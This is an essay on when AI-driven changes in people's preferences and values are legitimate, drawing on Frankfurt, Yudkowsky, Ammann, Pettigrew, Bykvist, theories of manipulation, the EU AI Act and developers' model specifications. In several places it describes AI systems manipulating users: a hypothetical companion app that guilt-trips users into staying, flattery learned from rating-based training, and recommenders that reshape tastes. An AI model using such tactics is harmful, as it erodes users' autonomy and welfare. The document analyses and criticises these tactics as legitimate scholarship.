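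Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, summarises Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A second-order volition is a wish that a particular desire be one's will, meaning the desire that actually moves one to act. Frankfurt's example of the difference is a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving so that he can understand his patients, but does not want to act on it. Someone with no second-order volitions is a "wanton", who does not care which of his desires wins. An unwilling addict wants his desire to abstain to win, but his craving moves him to act instead.

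This test is appealing in Alice's case because comparing her earlier and later requests does not settle which one the assistant should follow. If she still wishes that her concern for her health would prevail, the assistant has a reason to side with that concern. The test also distinguishes Diana, who may wish she felt like exercising, from Bob, who does not wish he believed in conspiracies.

However, a system can change higher-order preferences too. A chatbot that persuaded Bob to believe in conspiracies might also persuade him to admire people who see through official stories, and he would then have the beliefs he wished to have. Some evidence suggests that conversation can shift even people's broad values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), talking a decision through with any of three AI systems moved people's reported value priorities towards personal concerns. The prompt named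 no values and instructed the AI to leave the recommendation to the participant, yet the shift was about as large as those from deliberate attempts to change values. The shift was short-lived, and it appeared in reports of what mattered for a judgement, which are not quite the same as higher-order preferences. Still, if a company asked users about their ideals straight after a conversation, their answers might partly reflect the conversation's influence.

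A meta-preference can also be what most needs to change. A gay man who grew up among people who despised homosexuality may wish that he did not want men. A chatbot that helped him suppress the desire would pass the test, although the wish is what harms him. Many people also have no meta-preference on the matter. The jazz listener may never have considered what music she would like to love.

### Approval by an idealised self

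Ideal-advisor theories try to correct such errors by appealing to a better judge. In the philosopher Peter Railton's well-known version, what is good for a person is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and reasoned without error. The phrase "her actual self" matters because a fully informed person has no use for a guidebook but would want her uninformed self to read one.

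In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this does not help Fred by handing him box A. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would want if he knew better his "volition", and proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin by acting on the volition of humankind. It would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes agreed. In a later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky reserves the proposal for developers who are extremely confident they can align an AI with such a complicated target.

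In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky lists three ways an extrapolation of a person's wishes can become unreliable. "Spread" means that the result is unpredictable, "muddle" that the person's wishes contradict each other, and "distance" that the result would be hard to explain to her as she is now. He wanted all three to weaken the case for positive action more than the case for preventing something that people would regret. He also thought that a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, and that if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision is final.

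Yudkowsky used this idealisation to choose a goal for an AI, but it can also be used to judge a preference change. It works well for Bob if he converted because of false claims, since he would reject them if he were better informed. It is less useful for the jazz listener, because she has not missed any fact that would make ambient music better or worse.

Idealisation also requires a choice about what kind of reflection counts, and Franklin and colleagues argue that this choice expresses a meta-preference. One idealised Derek might read everything about poets' lives and think it over calmly. Another might spend a year as a poet first. Both are well informed, but the first could choose poetry and the second reject it. Paul's argument adds a further difficulty, because if full information includes knowing what it is like to be a vampire, the advisor has to become one, and then her advice has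 the same defect as the vampire friends' advice. Idealising someone is itself a way of changing her preferences, so it needs its own justification.

Yudkowsky anticipated part of this difficulty and required that volition be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". This gives people some control over how their volition is extrapolated, but it relies on a further wish, and we can ask the same question about that wish.

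A more modest approach uses judgements people have actually made after thinking. Keswani and colleagues suggest that developers could give less weight to answers people gave without deliberating on all the information in front of them. Deliberated answers can still be wrong, but developers can observe them. Developers can only predict what an idealised self would judge, and if a company's own AI makes the prediction, the company may have an interest in the result.

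### The regress of meta-preferences

If a person's meta-preferences license a change in her preferences, what licenses a change in her meta-preferences? The argument runs as follows.

1. A preference change is legitimate only if the person has a meta-preference that approves of it.
2. A meta-preference can make a change legitimate only if the person came to hold it legitimately.
3. People acquire their meta-preferences through preference change, for example from parents, friends and books.
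4. Each approving meta-preference therefore needs the approval of another, which needs the approval of another in turn.
5. Nobody has an endless supply of meta-preferences, and preferences that approve of one another in a circle cannot make one another legitimate.
6. Therefore no preference change is legitimate.

The conclusion is absurd because learning to love poetry can be legitimate, so at least one premise must be false. Rejecting the second premise, though tempting, would allow a system to change a user's ideals first and then change everything else with her approval.

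In 1975, the philosopher Gary Watson pressed a similar objection against Frankfurt's claim that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to one of her desires. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes Watson's reply that this is "arbitrary", because it amounts to refusing to go any higher. Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure". In a 1988 essay, he compared the person to someone checking a sum, who can reasonably stop once she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. Peeters thinks that Frankfurt's later accounts stop the regress but fail to explain what makes someone a person. They have a different problem as a test of AI influence, because a skilful persuader can produce exactly this confidence.

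Another reply is to require the person's approval both before and after the change. No single preference then has to be beyond question, and the system has to satisfy the person as they were before it influenced them. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their condition of reflective endorsement depends on when the person is asked, and they mention requiring endorsement over a period instead. Asking repeatedly would catch effects that wear off, like the shift in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. But always requiring approval beforehand would again rule out the child-free woman's transformation, while asking only afterwards would count a lasting conversion as legitimate.

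One can also deny that approval has to come from a higher-order preference. Franklin and colleagues hold that meta-preferences must be balanced against ordinary preferences, and they treat the wish for consistent ethics as a third-order preference. On this approach, a change is legitimate if it fits better with everything the person wants, at all levels, and the levels can support one another without a highest one. The gay man's love for his partner then counts against his shame. One problem is that people disagree about how much weight to give emotion against principle. Another is that thorough indoctrination can also make all of a person's preferences fit together.

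The most workable reply weakens the second premise, so that a meta-preference counts unless there is reason to distrust it. One good reason is that the system being assessed produced it. Bob's earlier ideals can then count against his conversion even though nobody has certified them, while the ideals he acquired from the system cannot count in favour of the conversion. This stops the regress, but legitimacy then depends partly on how a preference came about, and approval alone cannot show that.

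### A tutor, a therapy chatbot and a feed

The four tests give conflicting results for ordinary products. Suppose an AI tutor leads a bored pupil to love mathematics, a therapy chatbot makes a harshly self-critical client care less about his faults, and an engagement-driven feed gives a keen reader a taste for short clips.

| Test | AI tutor | Therapy chatbot | Engagement-driven feed |
|---|---|---|---|
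| Advance approval | Fails if the pupil would have refused | Passes if the client asked for this change | Fails, because nobody asked the reader |
| Later approval | Passes if she is glad to love mathematics | Passes even if he now excuses real faults | Passes if she is happy with her new taste |
| Higher-order approval | Unclear if she had no view about what she should love | Passes if he wishes he were less harsh | Fails if she wishes she still preferred books |
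| Idealised approval | Probably passes, if she learned what mathematics is like | Depends on how accurate his self-criticism was | Depends on whether calm reflection or enjoyment is the better guide |

Requiring the pupil's approval in advance is too strict a test for the tutor. A twelve-year-old cannot judge a love of mathematics that she has never felt, and schools teach her without waiting until she can. Parents can consent to the teaching, and the pupil's opinion years later is useful evidence, particularly if she has since had other teachers and other interests.

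Advance and higher-order approval are more practical for the therapy chatbot, because clients often arrive wanting to change. The chatbot could record a client's goals before treatment and ask him again before pursuing different ones. It should not count his growing trust in it as permission. The same applies to general chatbots. In the conversations with signs of attachment that Sharma and colleagues examined, users most often gave the AI the role of a substitute therapist, and such users may never have agreed on any goals.

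The feed has the weakest evidence of its users' approval, even though it collects the most responses. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment, shows more and more short, highly stimulating content, and may reduce its users' attention spans as a result. A view shows that a user watched a clip, but not whether she wanted to become someone who prefers clips to books. To find out whether she approves, the company would have to ask her about the change itself, ideally before it begins and again after she has spent some weeks away from the feed.

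## Does the way a change came about make it legitimate?

One can ask how a change in a person's preferences happened, rather than whether she approves of it. Nora Ammann, who argues in her essays that people's deepest values can change, illustrates this approach with three people who come to love jazz.

Daniel fell asleep at a jazz concert he went to with a friend, but he suspected he was missing something valuable. He spent several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. At first he struggled to pay attention, but eventually he loved jazz as much as his friend did. Elsa joined a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it. Finley was indifferent to jazz until a recommender system showed Finley many videos about its joys. A few weeks later, Finley was obsessed, going to concerts and reading books about it.

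All three end up loving jazz, and all may be glad of it. Elsa's case still seems wrong in a way that Daniel's doesn't. Since there is nothing wrong with loving jazz, Ammann concludes that the difference lies in the process by which they came to love it.

### The value change problem

The first of the three premises in Ammann's argument is that human values are malleable. Values is a broader term than preferences, but the argument covers both. One of her reasons for this premise is that human minds are limited. Nobody starts life with a view on everything they will encounter, so people have to form attitudes to things they have never considered. Twenty years ago, for example, hardly anyone had a preference between confiding in a chatbot and confiding in a friend.

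New values can replace old ones, as when a meat-eater becomes a vegetarian because she now thinks animals matter morally. They can also join existing values or refine them. Someone who thought honesty meant not telling lies may decide that it also rules out misleading people with true statements. Refinement is probably the hardest to detect, because the person would still describe her values in the same words.

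The second premise is that some changes are legitimate and others are not. Ammann takes the word from political philosophy, where legitimacy concerns an institution's procedures. A properly elected government can pass foolish laws and still be legitimate. She wants a procedural standard because people whose values have changed will judge the result by their new values. The premise is modest because it allows for degrees of legitimacy and unclear cases, and it doesn't require agreement on which changes are legitimate.

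The third premise is that AI systems can affect how people's values change, and will increasingly do so. In 2023, Ammann thought this relatively straightforward, given the use of AI in media, advertising, education and personal assistance. The month-long chatbot trials have since supported it experimentally, at least for people's preferences about chatbots.

Ammann concludes in *The Value Change Problem* that developers must ensure that AI systems "neither cause value change illegitimately, nor forestall legitimate cases" of it. The second duty is easier to overlook. Suppose Daniel had an assistant that learned his tastes from his behaviour. After he slept through the concert, it might reasonably infer that jazz bored him and suggest other things to do. That would serve his existing preference but make him less likely to develop the taste for jazz he was trying to acquire.

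In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann describes how AI systems can cause illegitimate value change and how legitimate change can be prevented. A system causes illegitimate change through "performative power" when its predictions influence the people it is predicting, as when a recommender makes its users' tastes easier to predict. "Value collapse", in which people make their values so explicit that they stop exploring them, can prevent legitimate change. For instance, a runner whose app turns fitness into a weekly score may stop asking what she wanted from running. Ammann argues that these risks already exist and will probably grow as AI systems become more capable and more common.

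### Trying to love something

Daniel's case follows the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, which is about how people work towards values they don't yet have. Daniel doesn't love jazz yet, so that can't be his reason for listening to it. Pleasing his friend isn't his only reason either, because then he could stop once she was pleased. Callard says aspirants act on "proleptic" reasons, which rest on an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". Daniel has a sense that jazz is worth loving, and he knows this sense is incomplete.

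Callard's account of aspiration partly answers L. A. Paul's vampire puzzle. A would-be vampire has to decide all at once, but an aspirant can move gradually and check at each stage whether the goal still seems worth pursuing. In a reply to a reader, Ammann described Paul's transformative experiences as something like a glitch in human rationality that people have to accept, whereas Callard presents aspiration as a rational way to develop new values.

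Callard's account explains how Daniel can reasonably pursue a taste he lacks, but it doesn't show that his inkling arose legitimately. His came from watching a friend enjoy herself, but a company could produce a similar inkling with an advertisement, then sell a subscription to an app that promises to turn its users into early risers or wine connoisseurs. The users' effort would be real, but the company would have chosen its direction, so effort alone is weak evidence of self-determination. Most aspirations begin with someone else's influence, though, so that influence alone can't make an aspiration illegitimate.

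### Being able to slow down, stop or turn back

Ammann's own criterion is how much the person determines the process herself, including whether she can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time. Elsa may have gone freely to her first few meetings, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to direct what was happening to her.

Finley's case falls somewhere between them. Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz, and commercial incentives probably shaped the recommendations more than any wish to broaden Finley's tastes. Such platforms can also encourage compulsive use, which makes it harder to reflect and change course. But a stream of videos is far less coercive than drugs and indoctrination, and Ammann considers the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. The listener whose streaming service gave her a taste for ambient music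 is in a similar position.

Finley could close the app at any moment, and so could Bob, who became a conspiracy theorist, but being able to stop is of little use to someone who doesn't notice the change or no longer wants to stop. If the criterion required only that a person could leave after she had changed, it would have the same weakness as later approval, because a system could satisfy it by removing her wish to leave. A better version would require that she could have noticed the change and stopped it while she still judged by her earlier preferences. For Finley, that might mean getting a message after two weeks that jazz had gone from none of the videos to half of them, and having a setting that reliably reversed the trend.

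A person may also be able to stop a change that was not self-determined. Mr. B., the patient whose brain implant left him devoted to Johnny Cash, did nothing to cultivate that taste, and the electrodes gave him no reason to like the music. But the change reversed whenever the stimulation stopped. He had also agreed to the operation, though not in order to change his taste in music. Few people would call the result illegitimate, which suggests that being able to reverse a change easily can sometimes make up for a lack of self-determination.

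#### Upbringing and education

Ammann plans to test her account against parenting and education, and both are hard cases for it. A toddler can't stop her parents from teaching her to share. If that makes the change illegitimate, then everyone's first values were formed illegitimately, and no later choice based on them can be fully self-determined.

One possible fix is to judge children's upbringing by whether it leaves them able to revise their values later. A girl who learns to share, and also learns to question what adults tell her, can later decide that her parents put too much weight on sharing. A girl raised in Elsa's cult, with no contact with outsiders, may never get the chance to reconsider what she was taught. On this standard, an AI tutor that gives a pupil a love of mathematics does nothing wrong if she remains free to lose interest in it later.

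For older pupils and adults, the freedom to resist a new preference may matter more than the freedom to avoid whatever produces it. A teenager in a compulsory music class hasn't chosen to hear jazz and can't walk out. But he can pass the course while still disliking it, and he can assess for himself the reasons and examples his teacher gives. Elsa, by contrast, isn't free to remain unmoved by her cult.

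#### Drugs and the limits of consent

One reader of Ammann's essays tried out a different criterion, under which a change is illegitimate if it comes from something physically rearranging the person's brain. This would rule out changes caused by an iron rod through the skull or by heroin. But antidepressants also alter the brain, and the reader thought it absurd to call recovery from depression illegitimate.

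Taking a drug voluntarily doesn't always make the resulting change legitimate. A patient might freely take an antidepressant that unexpectedly causes schizophrenia, a result she never agreed to. Requiring people to approve of the consequences beforehand doesn't settle every case either. Suppose someone is offered $1 million for each pill she takes, and each pill makes her 1 per cent more like a mass murderer. Each pill also makes the next more tempting, so she could approve of every step and still become someone she would now find horrifying. She could sign a contract to restrain her future self, but her future self would object to it, as Alice does when she orders fast food.

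Ammann's criterion handles the pills better than simple consent does because it applies to the whole process. Each pill weakens the person's wish to stop, so the later choices are less self-determined than the first. The antidepressant is a harder case because it works without any reflection by the patient. Yet depression can make it difficult to direct one's own life, so the drug may increase her self-determination. This is a reason to judge a process partly by the abilities it leaves a person with, as in the case of children.

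#### Changes that are welcome but irreversible

Another reader compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. A person might want such a change now, and might still endorse it if she knew more and had thought longer, even though she could not correct its course once it began. The reader suggested that the change would be illegitimate but acceptable, since acceptability also depends on the person's opinion of it.

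Ammann saw the appeal of this and agreed that people are sometimes better off committing to see something through. But she doubted that each person has a single idealised self whose opinion would settle the matter, and pointed out that nobody knows what such a self would accept. She admitted that her standard would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the process included some way for people to back out. She accepted losing some good changes because she thought abandoning legitimacy would risk much worse ones.

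The bridge example is a stronger objection to requiring the ability to stop than to requiring self-determination. Someone who understands the bridge and decides to cross it has still chosen her own course, as parents do when they decide to have a child. Irreversibility seems to call for better information and a freer choice at the outset, which are hard to ensure when a company designs the bridge and profits from each crossing.

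#### Ordinary social pressure

The reader who raised the antidepressants also thought that people exaggerate how bad most value shifts are. Anyone who joins a new social group adopts its values, at first by pretending and then sincerely, because pretending is hard to keep up. The reader saw nothing wrong with this and proposed tolerating a wide range of values and ruling out the rest. One reply was that the limits of that range are hard to specify, and that common sense about them has changed greatly over the centuries.

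Tolerating a range of values also makes Elsa's case unobjectionable, because loving jazz falls well within any reasonable range. But the reader did identify a real difficulty for procedural accounts, since normal social life involves a lot of pressure that nobody reflects on. In another exchange, a reader gave the examples of leaders whipping up nationalism and employers instilling a devotion to career success. Ammann agreed that such examples are common and that nobody fully escapes the ideology around them. People's preferences before they use an AI system are therefore not a neutral starting point. A chatbot that leads an overworked lawyer to care less about promotion may be undoing an earlier illegitimate change.

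### Four accounts of manipulation

The most common objection to a process like Elsa's is that it is manipulative. Illegitimate change is a broader category than manipulation, since an iron rod through the skull can change a person's preferences without manipulating them. Broadly, manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or subverting a person's capacity for reflective choice, but writers disagree about which features are essential.

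In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), Cass Sunstein counts an effort to influence people's choices as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage their capacity for reflection and deliberation. Manipulation in this sense comes in degrees and doesn't have to be secret, though people can disagree about how much engagement is sufficient.

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how that person decides. Because they require the influence to be covert, a salesman who openly nags his customers isn't manipulating them by their definition.

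Micah Carroll and three co-authors adapted the concept of manipulation to software in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). They identify four factors in earlier definitions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Their own definition uses the first three. A system is manipulative if it behaves as though it were pursuing an incentive to change someone, intentionally and covertly. Because of the words "as though", the definition applies whether or not software has intentions. It also doesn't require harm, so a system can manipulate someone for her own good.

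Ben Colburn is mainly concerned with the autonomy of the person who ends up with the preference. He objects to influences that work only if they stay hidden. In the fable of the sour grapes, a fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He could hardly keep that opinion if he understood that he held it only because they were out of reach. Many people don't know why they like jazz, but that ignorance is harmless if they would go on liking it once they found out. Colburn's condition also applies to preferences that adapt to a lack of options, even if nobody manipulated the person.

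A hypothetical companion app illustrates the differences. Whenever a user tries to say goodnight, the app tells him that it will be lonely without him. He feels guilty and stays, and after some months he prefers evenings with the app to evenings with friends. In one version, engineers wrote the line to reduce cancellations, and the app displays a notice explaining this every time. In the other, nobody disclosed the line's purpose, and it came from training on users' ratings, because people who heard it gave higher scores.

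| Account | Engineers wrote the line and disclosed its purpose | Training produced the line and nobody disclosed its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sunstein | Manipulative, because guilt does the work of reflection | Unclear, because no person made an effort to influence him |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Not manipulative, because nothing is hidden | Doubtful, because no person intended it |
| Carroll and co-authors (2023) | Not manipulative, because nothing is hidden | Manipulative, if the system behaves as though it intended the effect |
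| Colburn | No hidden influence, because the preference forms although he knows its cause | Hidden influence, if it works only while he is unaware of the cause |

The first version shows the limits of definitions that require secrecy. The experiment with warning labels on a sycophantic chatbot suggests that a company could disclose a technique and lose little of its effect. The second version is a problem for definitions that require a human manipulator, because Williams and colleagues found that training on ratings produced harmful flattery that no one had designed.

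An advantage of Colburn's test is that researchers could try it by telling people how they acquired a preference and seeing whether they keep it. But people can also keep a preference because the influence was thorough. If someone told the converted Bob that a recommender had made him a conspiracy theorist, he might dismiss the claim as part of the cover-up.

### The European Union's ban

Lawmakers have had to choose among these features too. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits selling, deploying or using certain manipulative AI systems, and has applied since February 2025. A system falls under the ban if it meets all of these conditions:

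1. It uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. Its objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. It thereby causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

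The European Commission originally proposed banning only subliminal techniques. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Parliament sought to add manipulative and deceptive ones, and that the ban now applies even where nobody intended to manipulate. It could therefore cover systems that learn manipulative behaviour in training, although the word "purposefully" in the ban leaves some room for argument. A companion provision, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes both provisions as concerned with covert influence and people's "cognitive autonomy".

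However, the Act's preamble also includes techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist, so the notice on the companion app's screen would not automatically protect the company. The preamble exempts lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy, and states that common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

The European Commission published guidelines on the prohibitions on 4 February 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are dated 29 July. The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the ban, but the law firm Wiggin notes that they are not binding.

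Preference change is not itself an element of the offence under the Act, which concerns distorted behaviour, particular decisions and significant harm. The Act would not protect Finley, whose new love of jazz harms nobody, or the jazz listener, who never made a decision that a regulator could identify. The companion app's user might have a case if he withdrew from his friends and became seriously unwell, but someone would have to show that he would otherwise have decided differently, which is difficult when his preferences shifted over months. The Act can therefore cover the worst cases of AI influence but not most gradual changes of taste. That may be a reasonable limit for a criminal-style prohibition, since so much ordinary influence is harmless.

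### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies' own rules are less enforceable but cover more of what happens in conversation. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI commits not to allow the models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the October 2026 revision left these red lines unchanged. The wording applies more clearly to a propagandist who uses a chatbot than to a chatbot that has learned to flatter.

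The revision addresses a model's own influence more directly. It makes human agency one of five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Users can ask a model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want this just because it expects them to like the answer.

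In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI also addresses the gap between what a user asks for and what she might want on reflection. The company warns that a model will fail people if it follows only literal instructions or seeks immediate approval, but risks paternalism if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

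This is close to Ammann's criterion, because the person stays in charge of any change of mind. It also suggests that the assistant could remind Alice why she had asked it to refuse, then order the fast food if she still wanted it. Under the 2025 rules, a later instruction normally overrides an earlier one from the same person, and Mowshowitz considers the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. People who deliberately bind their future selves may find this frustrating.

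Anthropic takes a somewhat different approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Anthropic wants Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Claude should also treat it as a warning sign if it is influencing someone in a way that it would not be comfortable disclosing or that the person would be upset to discover. The companion app's plea of loneliness would break these rules even when disclosed, because it would still exploit guilt. Anthropic judges emotional reliance on Claude by whether the person would endorse it on reflection, so its standard combines a test of process with idealised approval.

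Written rules don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. In its October 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says the Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave and acknowledges that they do not yet fully do so. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers for adherence to such specifications. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84 per cent on the version of Claude's constitution then in force. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent, but did worse on some important rules, including the one on avoiding political manipulation. Newer models have since replaced both.

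An audit of this kind also examines answers one at a time, whereas participants in the ChatGPT trial shifted towards confiding in AI after 28 days of conversations. A kind reply to someone having a bad day breaks none of these rules, and a reviewer who read any one of those conversations might have found nothing to object to.

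## How to judge welfare when preferences change

A change in preferences can leave a person worse off even if it involved no manipulation and broke none of the developer's rules. Judging whether it did requires a standard of welfare. Economists usually judge welfare by how well people's lives satisfy their preferences, but once those preferences change, this standard gives two answers, one based on the old preferences and one based on the new.

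Suppose Ruth spends most evenings with friends. She starts using a companion app, and after half a year she spends most evenings talking to it. The table shows how much she values each way of life before and after.

| | Evenings with friends (X) | Evenings with the app (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's old preferences | 10 | 4 |
| Ruth's new preferences | 2 | 8 |

Moving from X to Y has left her 6 points worse off by her old preferences and 6 points better off by her new ones. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares the problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks the problem explains why economists such as Stigler and Becker kept assuming for so long that tastes are fixed.

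Climate policy raises the same problem. A policy that reduces meat-eating lowers people's welfare if their taste for meat never changes, but lowers it less if they come to like other food. Konc, Mattauch and Stern (2022), in *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous*, accept that judging such a policy often requires deciding whether the old or the new preferences are better. They argue that if society avoids the question, special interests may shape people's preferences for their own benefit.

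### Why a satisfaction survey cannot decide

If the app's maker surveys Ruth after six months, she will truthfully say that she is happy with her evenings and would not go back. Her answer reflects only the second row of the table. An earlier survey would have recorded the 10 she gave her evenings with friends. The fall from 10 to 8 would suggest a small loss, but only if a point means the same to her at both times. She may have learned to appreciate the app's company, or lowered her standards for company in general.

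*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes a case in which later satisfaction is almost certain but is very weak evidence of a good choice. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will most likely love the child so much that she would not exchange it for any other. Her being glad later is no reason to conceive now, because she would have bonded with the other child too. Ruth's contentment is similarly weak evidence that the app is good for her if it makes most of its regular users content whether or not it is good for them.

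### Sour grapes and reasonable adaptation

People can also be content because they have few options. An adaptive preference is one shaped by a person's limited options. In the early 1980s, the philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If welfare consists in satisfying preferences, keeping the grapes out of reach doesn't make the fox worse off, because he no longer wants them. Elster objected that a preference can't justify the lack of options that produced it. He distinguished the fox, who doesn't notice his preference changing, from someone who deliberately trains herself to want less.

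If Ruth cancelled so often that her friends stopped inviting her, she may, like the fox, have lowered her rating of their company from 10 to 2 because she could no longer have it. Her higher rating of the app, up from 4 to 8, could still reflect real appreciation. An evaluator should therefore find out which rating changed, and whether her old way of life was still available to her when it did.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and to the position of women. People who have long been deprived may adjust their hopes to what they can get and report that they are satisfied. Sen cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but only 2.5 per cent of the widows described their health as ill or indifferent. Sen thought the widows were, if anything, worse off. He and Nussbaum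 concluded that governments should look at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences in 2009. Everyone's options are limited, and it is often sensible to stop wanting what one cannot have. A climber who loses the use of her legs may come to prefer chess, and it would be odd to dismiss her preference because an injury caused it. Bruckner held that such a preference can give her good reasons to act if she would endorse it on reflection. If Ruth's friends had all moved abroad, her new preference might be a reasonable adaptation. The defence is weaker if the app drove her friends away, especially if it also influenced the reflection that leads her to endorse her new preference.

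### Requiring both measures to agree

A cautious evaluator could count a change as an improvement only if the person prefers it under both their old and new preferences. Carroll and colleagues similarly require a policy to satisfy every possible self. In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel apply the idea to choices. Roughly, they count one option as unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Ruth used to choose her friends over the app and now chooses the app, so neither is unambiguously better. This rule never overrules people's choices, but it can't rank two options when a person's preference between them has reversed.

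Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, shows that agreement between the two measures can also mislead. Suppose a person could lead either of two lives, and would value both at −20 if she led the first and both at 20 if she led the second. She would be indifferent between them whichever she led, so the rule treats them as equal, even though she would detest the first life while leading it and love the second. By this rule, a feed that made its users hate every way of spending an evening would do no more harm than one that made them love all of them.

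With three possible lives, the rule can produce a cycle. Suppose a person leading life 1 would rank the lives 3, 1, 2 from best to worst. Leading life 2, she would rank them 1, 2, 3, and leading life 3, she would rank them 2, 3, 1. If an evaluator comparing two lives consults only the selves who would lead them, life 1 beats life 2, life 2 beats life 3, and life 3 beats life 1. Consulting all three selves for every comparison removes the cycle, but the selves then disagree about every pair.

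### Adding up a person's selves

Pettigrew proposes that people treat a decision about their future as a group decision among their past, present and future selves. Each self values an outcome, and the group's value is a weighted sum. If Ruth's old preferences have weight w and her new ones 1 − w, the totals are:

Friends: 10w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 8w

App: 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w

If the old and new preferences have equal weight, both ways of life score 6. Life with friends scores higher if the old preferences have more than half the weight, and life with the app scores higher if they have less.

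The result also depends on which selves belong to the group. The sums above count how both Ruths value both lives. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short essay on the book, Pettigrew describes the group as the selves who make up a person's life, such as his selves before and after adopting a child. On this reading, Ruth's later self would never exist if she never used the app, so her life with friends would be worth 10. Her life with the app would be worth 8 − 4w, which is never more than 8, so the life with friends is better whatever the weights.

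Pettigrew thinks people must give some weight to their future selves, who are affected by their decisions, and to past selves whose sacrifices they benefit from. He would give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one. Burri's main objection, in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022), is that this view leaves too much open. Fernando can bind himself to give a tenth of his pension to charity, though he knows that his retired self would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Giving closer selves more weight favours his present, generous values. But by the same reasoning, Fernanda, whose values will change in the opposite direction, should commit herself to the portraits. Burri finds it at least as reasonable to give more weight to her later, morally better values.

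Weighting by closeness causes a further problem for an evaluator, because the present self changes. If the present Ruth always has most of the weight, the sums above favour her friends before she uses the app and favour the app afterwards.

### Judging each life by the person who leads it

Before Pettigrew's book appeared, Bykvist had objected to adding up different selves' views of the same life. In one of his examples, two possible selves both value life 1 at 0 and life 2 at 20. A third self, who would lead neither life, values them at 50 and 5. Life 1 therefore has the higher total, 50 to 45, even though the person would value it at 0 while leading it.

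His alternative is to ask how much a person would value each life while leading it. Ruth values her evenings with friends at 10 when she prefers friends, and her evenings with the app at 8 when she prefers the app, so she is 2 points better off with friends. Her opinion of either life while she is leading the other doesn't count. An evaluator could estimate the difference by comparing how much the app's users value their lives with how much similar people who have never used it value theirs.

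Bykvist worked this out for people whose attitudes stay constant for life, and he sets aside conflicts between earlier and later preferences. The comparison also needs a common scale. Pettigrew considers a "zero-one rule", which gives each self's worst option 0 and its best option 1. Friends then score 1 for the old Ruth and the app scores 1 for the new Ruth, so Bykvist's difference disappears. He replies that people compare strengths of feeling all the time, as when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath.

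A more serious worry is that an AI system could pass Bykvist's test by making people easier to please. If the app got Ruth to value its company at 12, he would have to count the change as a benefit, whatever she thought of it beforehand. His model assumes that all the preferences in it are already rational, autonomous and authentic, which might exclude Ruth's new preference. But then the evaluator must decide which changes are legitimate before judging whether Ruth is better off.

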